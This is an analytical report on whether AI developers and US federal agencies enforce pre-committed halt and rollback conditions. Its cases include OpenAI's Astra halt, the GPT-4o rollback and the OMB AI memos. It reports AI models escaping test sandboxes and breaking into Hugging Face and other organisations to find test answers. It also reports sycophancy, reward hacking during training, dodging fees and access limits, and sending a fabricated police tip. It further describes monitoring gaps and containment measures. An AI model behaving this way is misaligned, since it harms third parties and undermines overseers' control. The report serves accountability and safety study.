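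A pause can be short if its purpose is to put controls in place before the next model arrives. OpenAI says it restarted the large run only after the new requirements were in force. In its 18 November document, it explained that it can't yet rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It cited the 10,000 agents as an example of why research needs strict controls.

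The new model makes the missing end date more important. If it was at least as good at hacking as Astra, the instruction to halt also applied to it, and OpenAI was allowed to keep training it only if the Critical standard already existed. OpenAI has not published enough to show that the standard existed.

### What became of the halt

OpenAI announced on 18 August, 11 days after the trigger, that it would change its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI had said in 2025 that the Critical level would need more work, and the events of August showed that it was right. That makes the rewrite less suspect, even though it came just as the rule began to constrain the company. The greater fault is that OpenAI updated the framework so late. If it had written a Critical standard in advance, outsiders could have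 compared its conduct with a text that it did not draft under pressure.

The replacement does not appear to have been published yet. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

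OpenAI's 18 November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, under the supervision of a board committee. The document describes OpenAI's current practice and does not replace the Preparedness Framework, so the framework's 2025 text, including the word "halt", still seems to be in force.

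The new approach could be stricter than the old one, because the developer would have to justify every major training run, and show that continuing was safe, long before a model became Critical. It could also be looser in practice, because "the evidence falls short" is an even vaguer trigger than the ability to break into hardened systems. Readers can judge the rewrite by whether it states what OpenAI must stop and what must exist before it can start again.

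The new text can't change the verdict on Astra, because the April 2025 version was in force when the trigger occurred.

### Two earlier thresholds, with safeguards ready

Developers had reached lower thresholds before, with much less disruption. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under its ASL-3 protections. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

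By then, Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. This rule is much clearer than OpenAI's.

It was also clear that Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards before release. It added filters that automatically block help with such weapons while the model is writing its answers, and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy them. Anthropic released the model with the protections on, and no delay is publicly known. This counts as enforcement, although Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard about a week earlier.

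In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding its testing. It cited this precedent when it announced the first results on Astra. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High, the first time it had done so for any system. OpenAI did this as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice create a biological weapon.

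OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with the safeguards its framework requires at the High level, so this condition also counts as enforced. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

These cases support the original argument for setting conditions early. Both companies anticipated a threshold, prepared for it and then treated it as crossed despite their uncertainty. The cases are weaker evidence of whether either company would stop. A developer with its safeguards ready can declare a threshold crossed and still release the model on schedule, so it loses relatively little by being cautious about the label. Astra was different because the framework required a halt and the safeguards for its level did not yet exist, and OpenAI complied only in part.

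### Claude Mythos Preview, restricted without a rule

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It instead gave access to selected organisations, which used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

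No written condition appears to have required the restriction. Anthropic said in the model's system card, the safety and capability report released with it, that its Responsible Scaling Policy was not the reason for the decision. Two months earlier, the company had removed its original pause commitment from that policy.

The decision therefore resembles the hospital's suspension of its triage tool over a privacy fault. No promise required Anthropic to restrict the model, and the company was free to choose when to end the restriction.

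About two months later, in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public with additional safeguards. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

The longest of these delays followed no written rule, while the framework with the most drastic rule led to a partial pause of a few weeks. A restricted release is therefore poor evidence for the strength of a safety framework unless the framework required the restriction. There are too few cases to conclude that written conditions make no difference.

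| Model | Trigger | Required consequence | Action taken | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help with weapons | ASL-3 safeguards before release | Released with ASL-3 safeguards | None known | Enforced, with a reservation about the narrowed security standard |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenAI treated the system as High in biology as a precaution | High-level security and misuse safeguards before release | Released with High-level safeguards | None known | Enforced |
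| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | None in writing; Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability | None | Access for selected organisations only | About two months until a general release of a similar model | None of the six, because no condition applied |
| Astra (August–September 2026) | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability, then confirmed it | Halt to development until OpenAI had specified Critical-level safeguards; safeguards during development | Paused non-compliant work and the largest training run; continued some Astra work; restricted cyber functions at release | Up to 27 days for the release; at least 10 days for the training run | Partly enforced |

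## Rollbacks after an incident: promised in advance or improvised

When a company withdraws an AI system because it has caused harm, the rollback is promised if a written condition already required it, and improvised if managers decide after the harm what to withdraw, for how long, and on what terms to bring it back. One test is whether an outsider who had read the company's policies the day before could have predicted the withdrawal. Such an outsider could have predicted the hospital's suspension of its triage tool after an eleventh miss, but not the tool's suspension over a privacy fault.

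Since April 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each withdrawn or restricted something after an incident, but none appears to have done so because a published rule required it. The incidents are more useful as evidence of how fast a company acts when it is free to choose, what it will give up, and whether it writes a rule for next time.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

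OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes day by day how the company released a new version of a model and then withdrew it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

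Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they worried mostly about its tone and style and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The managers gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the model, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

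The model's good test results were less reassuring than they looked, because the test measured user approval, and training the model to win approval was probably part of the problem. The update had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

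No condition set in advance required OpenAI to roll back the model. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that malicious users might do with a model. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy but didn't commit the company to withdrawing a sycophantic model.

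Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

Under these rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update, but it might not have, since OpenAI did not say how many uneasy testers it would take to stop a launch. The new rules also apply only before a launch. OpenAI did not name a level of bad behaviour that would make it withdraw an update already in use, so the next withdrawal could be as improvised as the first.

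### The Hugging Face incident and the training pause

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Fortune reported that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

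In late May, an internal team had already noticed an agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) communicating through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those observations were. They fixed the problems they had found, and the evaluations resumed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
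|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes unapproved communication and internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage caused by agents |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

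OpenAI decided to stop the runs about seven weeks after the first observation, but it began stopping them on the day the alert arrived. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion itself.

OpenAI's descriptions of the delay differ slightly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes its technical report as conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but the summary OpenAI published the same day uses "should" instead of "could". "Should" implies that staff fell short of some standard, and OpenAI did have an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. If that plan required someone to stop a run when an agent reached the internet without permission, OpenAI failed to honour it in May; otherwise, the plan contained no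 such promise. OpenAI says it is adding clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart, which suggests that the earlier plan was vague on these points.

The company's published framework would not have settled the matter either, since it requires only a review when safeguards seem to be failing.

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered only some aspects of training. Work on customer products continued, and customers kept everything they were already using. OpenAI gave up research time and computing power, and said it had "incurred great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

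It is hard to say how much of this the incident caused. A source told Axios that the break-in had begun a broader change in how AI companies thought about scaling up safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Astra's test results also arrived in those weeks, and a written condition did apply to Astra. The delay to the largest run may therefore have been partly promised in advance and partly improvised, and a researcher counting rollbacks could reasonably count it as either.

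OpenAI let work restart gradually as it met the new security requirements, and OpenAI itself judged when they were met. Its new 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious monitoring alert is the closest that any of these incidents came to producing a rollback condition, because it has a trigger, a consequence and a deadline, and requires whoever wants to continue to justify doing so. OpenAI eventually wants the most severe alerts to shut the activity down automatically.

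Such a rule depends on the monitors, which were not running on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to make the monitors better at spotting the same kinds of behaviour, so they might do worse with unfamiliar ones.

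### Anthropic stops its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. It began its review on 23 July and found records that day suggesting that its Claude models might have reached the internet during hacking tests, and it stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company identified three incidents the next day. In each, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems while trying to complete an exercise. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, although the test instructions said there was none.

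Anthropic stopped the tests on suspicion, before it had confirmed any break-ins. The earliest incident dated from April, so about three months had passed without anyone noticing. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either. Only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed were involved in the incidents, so someone reading a small sample would almost certainly have missed them.

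The tests were running again by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the measures the company put in place before resuming them, including an automatic filter that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards had to commit to practices such as checking before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.

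Anthropic had also paused some of its higher-risk training environments. Most reinforcement learning had resumed after several weeks. Some environments were still paused until a person could review them, and others until an improved version of the filter was ready. Anthropic set these conditions after it had stopped the work, but they are fairly specific, and it is easier to check whether someone has reviewed an environment than whether it is safe.

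In October, Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably caught Claude acting on real websites in ways that nobody intended. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases of this behaviour, such as Claude getting around a fee or an access restriction to reach data. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one case Claude sent an invented tip to a police department through an online form.

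Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July, and said their real-world impact was minimal. But the October suspension was broader, because it also cut off ordinary evaluations that need real websites to measure how well Claude does real tasks. In July, Anthropic had stopped only cybersecurity tests, most of which were never meant to have internet access. One possible reason for the difference is that the new cases came from the ordinary evaluations, where internet access was intentional and tighter sealing would not have helped.

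The suspension was still in force on 12 October, when Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported on it. It is unclear whether Anthropic has lifted it since. The condition for ending it gives the company wide discretion, because "reliably" has no numerical threshold and Anthropic itself confirms whether the condition is met. According to Rijo, Anthropic said that the new tools had already blocked every case in its report. It still kept the suspension in place, so it evidently wanted more than success on known examples. Rijo also notes that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it had found or how many records it had searched. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate how common the behaviour is or how good the tools would have to be.

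### Grok's image editing

The restrictions on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, applied to a feature that the public was already using heavily. Around the start of January 2026, people were asking Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images, which Grok then posted on the social network X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X.

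X first limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. A few days later, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. No published rollback condition is known to have required either step.

The restrictions worked only partly. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get it to make sexualised pictures of people, even after telling it that those people had not consented. This would count as partial enforcement at best, even if a written rule had required the restrictions.

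### Whether cheap rollbacks come faster

Companies probably roll back faster when they can easily restore an older version, and more slowly when users or revenue depend on the feature. To test this, it helps to separate how long a problem existed before the company recognised it from how long the company then took to act.

| Case | Before the company recognised the problem | From recognition to action | What the company gave up |
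|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Three days from the start of the rollout, after unease among testers | Hours for a first fix; a day to begin the full rollback | An update a few days old |
| OpenAI's hacking evaluations | About seven weeks from the first observation by staff | Same day | Test runs |
| OpenAI's training pause | The same seven weeks | Roughly two weeks or less | Two weeks of some training, and longer for the largest run |
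| Anthropic's hacking evaluations | About three months from the earliest incident | Same day | Test runs |

The figure for the training pause is based on the assumption that the two weeks had ended by the time OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, 30 days after the alert.

GPT-4o fits the first half of the proposition well, since the old version was ready and OpenAI restored it almost at once. It also seems consistent with the second half, if the dependence that matters is on the specific thing the company would withdraw. Hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT, but they did not rely on a change that was a few days old, and OpenAI could undo that change without taking the product away.

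In a less public case from February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned the habit. The model had no customers yet, so Anthropic lost only those three days of work.

When OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their hacking tests, they had no older version to restore, but stopping was cheap and disappointed no customers. Both acted the same day. OpenAI took longer to begin its training pause, which cost much more, and exempted its work on customer products. This is consistent with the second half of the proposition, although part of the delay may have been the time OpenAI needed to understand what had happened.

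Grok also fits the second half. The company first removed the feature for non-paying users on X and left it available to subscribers. A company mainly concerned with the harm would have had no reason to exempt subscribers, unless it believed they were easier to identify and hold responsible.

Anthropic's conduct in spring 2026 fits less well. In April it froze all changes to its models' training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new feature development. The teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier work. These measures were expensive, and no single public incident had forced them. But Anthropic postponed future products and did not withdraw any it was already selling.

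The clearest case of a company quickly withdrawing a product it was selling followed a government order. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after their release. Anthropic disagreed with the decision but suspended both models for all users, as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported. By the end of August, Anthropic was again referring to customers who used Fable 5. Because the government ordered it, the withdrawal was neither promised in advance nor improvised, but it shows that a company can withdraw a valuable model in days if it has to. The prospect of losing revenue probably slows a rollback mainly when the company is free to decide.

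These cases come mostly from companies that chose to disclose them, which may make the record look better than it is. According to KQED, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, because the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety evaluation. A company that recognised a similar problem and left the system running would have had little reason to announce it.

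Even in the disclosed cases, the cost of a rollback explains only why OpenAI and Anthropic took hours to stop their hacking tests after they recognised the problem. They took weeks or months to recognise it, and money doesn't seem to have been the main reason for that longer delay. OpenAI was not running its monitors on the relevant tests, and what one team saw in May did not reach the people who needed to know. Anthropic usually checked only a sample of its test records, after the tests had ended.

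A rollback promised in advance could have shortened the longer delay, but only if staff were also required to check for the conditions that triggered it. If OpenAI had adopted a rule in April 2026 that staff must stop any run in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, the rule would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. A team had already seen the unauthorised access, and the rule would have worked if that team had known about it and had the authority to stop the run.

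## Waivers and extensions: conditional approvals in government

In March 2024 the White House set a rollback condition for US federal agencies. By 1 December, each agency had to put safeguards around any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using it. Two weeks after the deadline, the agencies had reported 227 such systems and held extensions for 206 of them.

An extension is a kind of waiver, in which a named official excuses a named system from the rule until a stated date.

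### Why a waiver is easier to check than a new rule

Suppose the hospital's triage tool exceeds its 5% limit on missed urgent cases in December, and the directors exempt it until the end of March. In May, a patients' group can look up who signed the exemption and ask whether the hospital had brought the miss rate below 5% or switched the tool off by April. If the directors had instead raised the limit to 8%, the tool would be within its limit and the group would have no expiry date to ask about.

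Outsiders can also count waivers. If an authority excuses two systems out of 200, its rule probably fits those two badly. If it excuses 180, hardly anyone is following the rule, though a high share in the first year may only mean that the deadline came too early. What happens when the waivers expire is more informative. If the systems then comply or stop, the waivers delayed enforcement. If officials renew the waivers every time, or someone changes the rule before they expire, they amount to non-enforcement, even if officials carefully documented their reasons.

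### The 2024 rule

The condition came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) set nine minimum safeguards for all the AI it covered. Before using a system, an agency had to assess its likely impact, test it under realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Once the system was running, staff had to monitor it and review its risks at least once a year. AI that affected people's rights needed six more safeguards, such as checks for discrimination, notice to anyone who received an adverse decision and, where practicable, a way to opt out and deal with a person.

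An agency that could not do this had two lawful ways to keep a system running. One was to ask OMB for an extension of up to one year. The agency had to explain why it could not comply, how it was managing the risks in the meantime and how it would put all the safeguards in place. OMB said it would not renew extensions.

The other way was a waiver from the agency's own chief AI officer, who had to find in writing that a particular safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate the decision, had to report it to OMB within 30 days and had to certify every year that the waiver was still valid. There was no limit on how many years a waiver could last. Agencies also had to publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, as far as the law allowed.

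As designed, this process is close to ideal because OMB, which did not run the AI in question, decided on the extensions, and they ended on a known date.

### Extensions for nine systems in ten

The *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a page kept by the federal government's CIO Council of chief information officers, lists 206 extensions among 227 systems, or 91%. At most 21 systems can have met the December deadline in full, and fewer if chief AI officers had waived safeguards for some of them. In deciding on requests, OMB considered the agencies' reasons, their plans and how taking the AI offline would interrupt critical services. The count excludes any requests OMB refused, so it doesn't show how demanding OMB was.

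The 91% may be too high for the whole government because some agencies reported late. By 23 January 2025, the total in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had grown to 351 covered systems, including 145 at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 124 at the Department of Justice. If the number of extensions stayed at 206, the share would be 59%.

Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, described the same inventory more positively in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025). She wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", a phrase that does not fit 206 of 227 systems. But she also reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the covered systems and independent evaluations for more than 70%. If those figures are right, at most 45 of the 227 lacked an assessment and at most 68 lacked an evaluation, so at least 93 of the systems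 with extensions had both. Many agencies apparently had most of the safeguards and lacked one or two. The rule seems to have led agencies to do a good deal of work, even though few systems fully complied on time.

The extensions did not yet amount to a failure to enforce the rule, which was eight months old when the deadline arrived. The real test of enforcement would come on 1 December 2025, when the last extensions expired.

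### The replacement

That test never took place. On 3 April 2025, after a change of president, OMB replaced the memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The new memo kept the central condition, that an agency must "safely discontinue" covered AI that lacks the minimum safeguards, and gave agencies 365 days to comply.

| | 2024 memo (M-24-10) | 2025 memo (M-25-21) |
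|---|---|---|
| AI covered | "Safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Minimum safeguards | Nine, plus six for AI that affects rights | Seven |
| Extensions | From OMB, once, for up to a year | None |
| Waivers | From the agency's chief AI officer, certified yearly | The same |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
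| Who may decide that a presumptively risky use is not covered | The chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |

The seven safeguards are testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a way to appeal and a way to give feedback. Independent review remains as part of the impact assessment. The right to opt out, the duty to notify people of adverse decisions and the separate checks for discrimination are gone, although the impact assessment must still consider civil rights.

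For a system with an extension, the new memo moved the last possible date from 1 December 2025 to 3 April 2026. The delay was short and came with pages of new policy, which suggests that OMB had larger aims than rescuing late systems. But it still gave a second postponement to systems that OMB had said would get only one. Some agencies needed the extra time. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported before the new deadline that the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. Under the old rule, any of the nine already in use in 2024 would have had to stop by December 2025 unless the FBI had a waiver for it.

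### April 2026

By the second deadline, agencies were using much more AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the total at 3,611 uses, of which agencies had labelled 445 high-impact. Not all of the 445 had to comply, because the figure includes pilots, retired systems and projects not yet in use. Veterans Affairs, for example, reported 215 high-impact uses, but only about 90 were in regular use.

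Nobody appears to have published a government-wide count of systems that met the deadline. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* comes closest, with a tally of OMB's data file. Agencies said they had completed pre-deployment testing for 45 of the 445 systems and were still working on it for 82, and they entered nothing for the other 318. Only 16 systems had an established way to appeal. A blank does not mean that the work wasn't done, and Veterans Affairs, which probably accounts for most of the blanks, filled in its entries later. Even so, the inventory was less informative than in 2024, when officials could at least say how many systems had an impact assessment.

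FedScoop, which covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their answers did not always match their own inventories, as described later that month in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported safeguards for all 90 high-impact systems in use; retired four others or moved them back to development |
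| Labor | One high-impact system, compliant; said it had paused or discontinued anything below standard |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails; its inventory showed no finished independent review |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact systems |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One high-impact system in use without all the safeguards; relabelled another as not high-impact |
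| Energy | Relabelled both of its high-impact systems in use as not high-impact |
| Justice; Homeland Security | No updated inventory |

The four systems at Veterans Affairs are the best evidence that the condition led an agency to stop using an AI system. They are about 4% of the department's systems in use, and some may return once they have the safeguards. Labor did not say how many systems it had paused. The State Department's pilot may not have needed the safeguards. The public learned nothing in April about the 169 high-impact systems at Justice and Homeland Security, which were more than a third of the 445 total.

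Homeland Security published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the safeguard entries and retired three high-impact systems. Since 2019, one of them, Hurricane Score, had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. It is unclear whether the condition contributed to its retirement. One researcher guessed that the tool had not been much help.

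The department also moved a licence-plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to pilot status, and deleted the entries on the reader's safeguards. The new status is a real restriction only if officers now use the reader in a small trial rather than as before.

The public evidence doesn't show whether Homeland Security ran dozens of systems unlawfully from April to July. The memo required agencies to document their safeguards by 3 April and be ready to report them to OMB, but not to publish the documents that day. The department may have completed its documents on time and posted them late, particularly as a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. Or it may have written the assessments in June.

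### Hardly any waivers

FedScoop found surprisingly few waivers for the 2026 deadline, and most inventories did not mention any. One of the few was at the Department of Energy, whose chief AI officer waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so the review was not required.

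The Environmental Protection Agency openly listed a system that lacked some safeguards and kept it in use, with no mention of a waiver, so a low number of waivers does not necessarily mean that almost every agency complied. No official is known to have granted an exception, and the agency carried on as though the deadline were a target, which is closer to reinterpreting the rule than waiving it. A waiver would have required a senior official to sign a finding about that specific system, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish the reasons, but being late required none of this. Extensions no longer existed in the 2026 round, and their removal may have made the rule stricter only in appearance, because an agency that was behind no longer had to apply to anyone, as it had in 2024.

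Agencies could also remove a system from the rule entirely by determining that it was not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that they did this for 110 uses they had presumed to be high-impact, nearly one for every four they labeled high-impact.

Waivers may become more common, and agencies differ a lot in how freely they plan to grant them. The National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", as National Law Review noted. Homeland Security's new policy of October 2026 lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on prohibited uses, as FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported. The strength of that policy therefore depends on who holds the job. OMB's memos let a chief AI officer waive one or more of the safeguards, but only for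 a specific system and after a written risk assessment.

### California suspends Cruise

By contrast, in October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took away permission for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run driverless cars. The DMV decides which companies may operate such cars on public roads, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides which may carry passengers. On 10 August 2023, the commission had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

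The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits if it found the cars unsafe for public operation or if the company misrepresented information about their safety. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in mid-August, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise did.

On the night of 2 October a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

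Cruise met the DMV the next day, and their accounts of the meeting conflict. The DMV said that the video it saw ended at the first stop, that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. Employees who knew about the dragging had relied on the video to show it and had not mentioned it themselves. The law firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no plan to deceive them. In a later settlement with federal prosecutors, however, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to influence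 a federal investigation.

On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and driverless service, citing the safety of the cars and misrepresentation. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV to get the permits back. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Two days later it halted driverless operations nationwide, and it then recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained the driverless permits.

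The DMV enforced its conditions. It had written its grounds for withdrawal in advance, found that they applied, and withdrew permission 11 days after it saw the full video.

### Who could stop the system, and who would miss it

The DMV owned none of Cruise's robotaxis and lost nothing when they left the streets. Cruise and General Motors bore most of the cost. Passengers in San Francisco could still take a taxi or one of the driverless cars run by Cruise's rival, Waymo.

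A federal chief AI officer is in a much more awkward position, because the officer works for the agency that uses the AI and M-25-21 makes promoting AI there part of the job. If the officer stops a system, colleagues lose a tool and the public may lose a service. Those losses can be a good reason for patience. Veterans Affairs uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and switching off a useful medical tool because its impact assessment is a month late could harm patients. But the prospect of such losses also means that the officer hears mostly from people who want a waiver. OMB was better placed to refuse in 2024 because the tools weren't its own, though it too counted interruptions to services in favour of an extension. Under M-25-21, issued in 2025, OMB mainly receives reports. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a non-compliant system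 cannot rely on it in court.

The federal trigger was far clearer than the DMV's, but harder for outsiders to observe. It listed the required safeguards and set a date a year ahead, whereas "unsafe for public operation" is a matter of judgement. But the San Francisco crash happened on a city street and involved an injured woman, emergency crews and a recording, while the federal trigger was a missing document inside an agency. Even then, the DMV didn't learn about the worst part of the crash until another agency mentioned it. A veteran whose scan goes through an AI tool has no comparable way of learning that nobody finished the independent review.

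The Cruise suspension is a single case, and it is famous partly because the DMV acted, so it can't show that outside regulators generally enforce their conditions. The cases also differ in seriousness. A missing assessment may never hurt anyone, but the Cruise car had already injured someone, and it is fair to expect a regulator to move faster after an injury. In the federal cases, a clear condition written well in advance did not by itself get many systems switched off when the agencies that depended on those systems also judged whether those systems complied.

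## Reading or measuring a condition so that it does not apply

US agencies took 110 AI uses out of the federal safeguards rule by deciding that they were not high-impact after all. Some of those decisions were probably right, because a broad rule also covers harmless systems. But when an organisation leaves the wording of a rollback condition unchanged and decides for itself what it means, outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision was correct or just convenient.

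### Clarification or reinterpretation

Suppose the hospital's triage tool misses 11 of 200 urgent patients in 30 days, or 5.5%. Two of the 11 went home before a doctor saw them and came back by ambulance. The directors' rule doesn't mention patients who leave. If the hospital excludes those two, the miss rate falls to 9 of 198, or 4.5%, and the tool stays in use.

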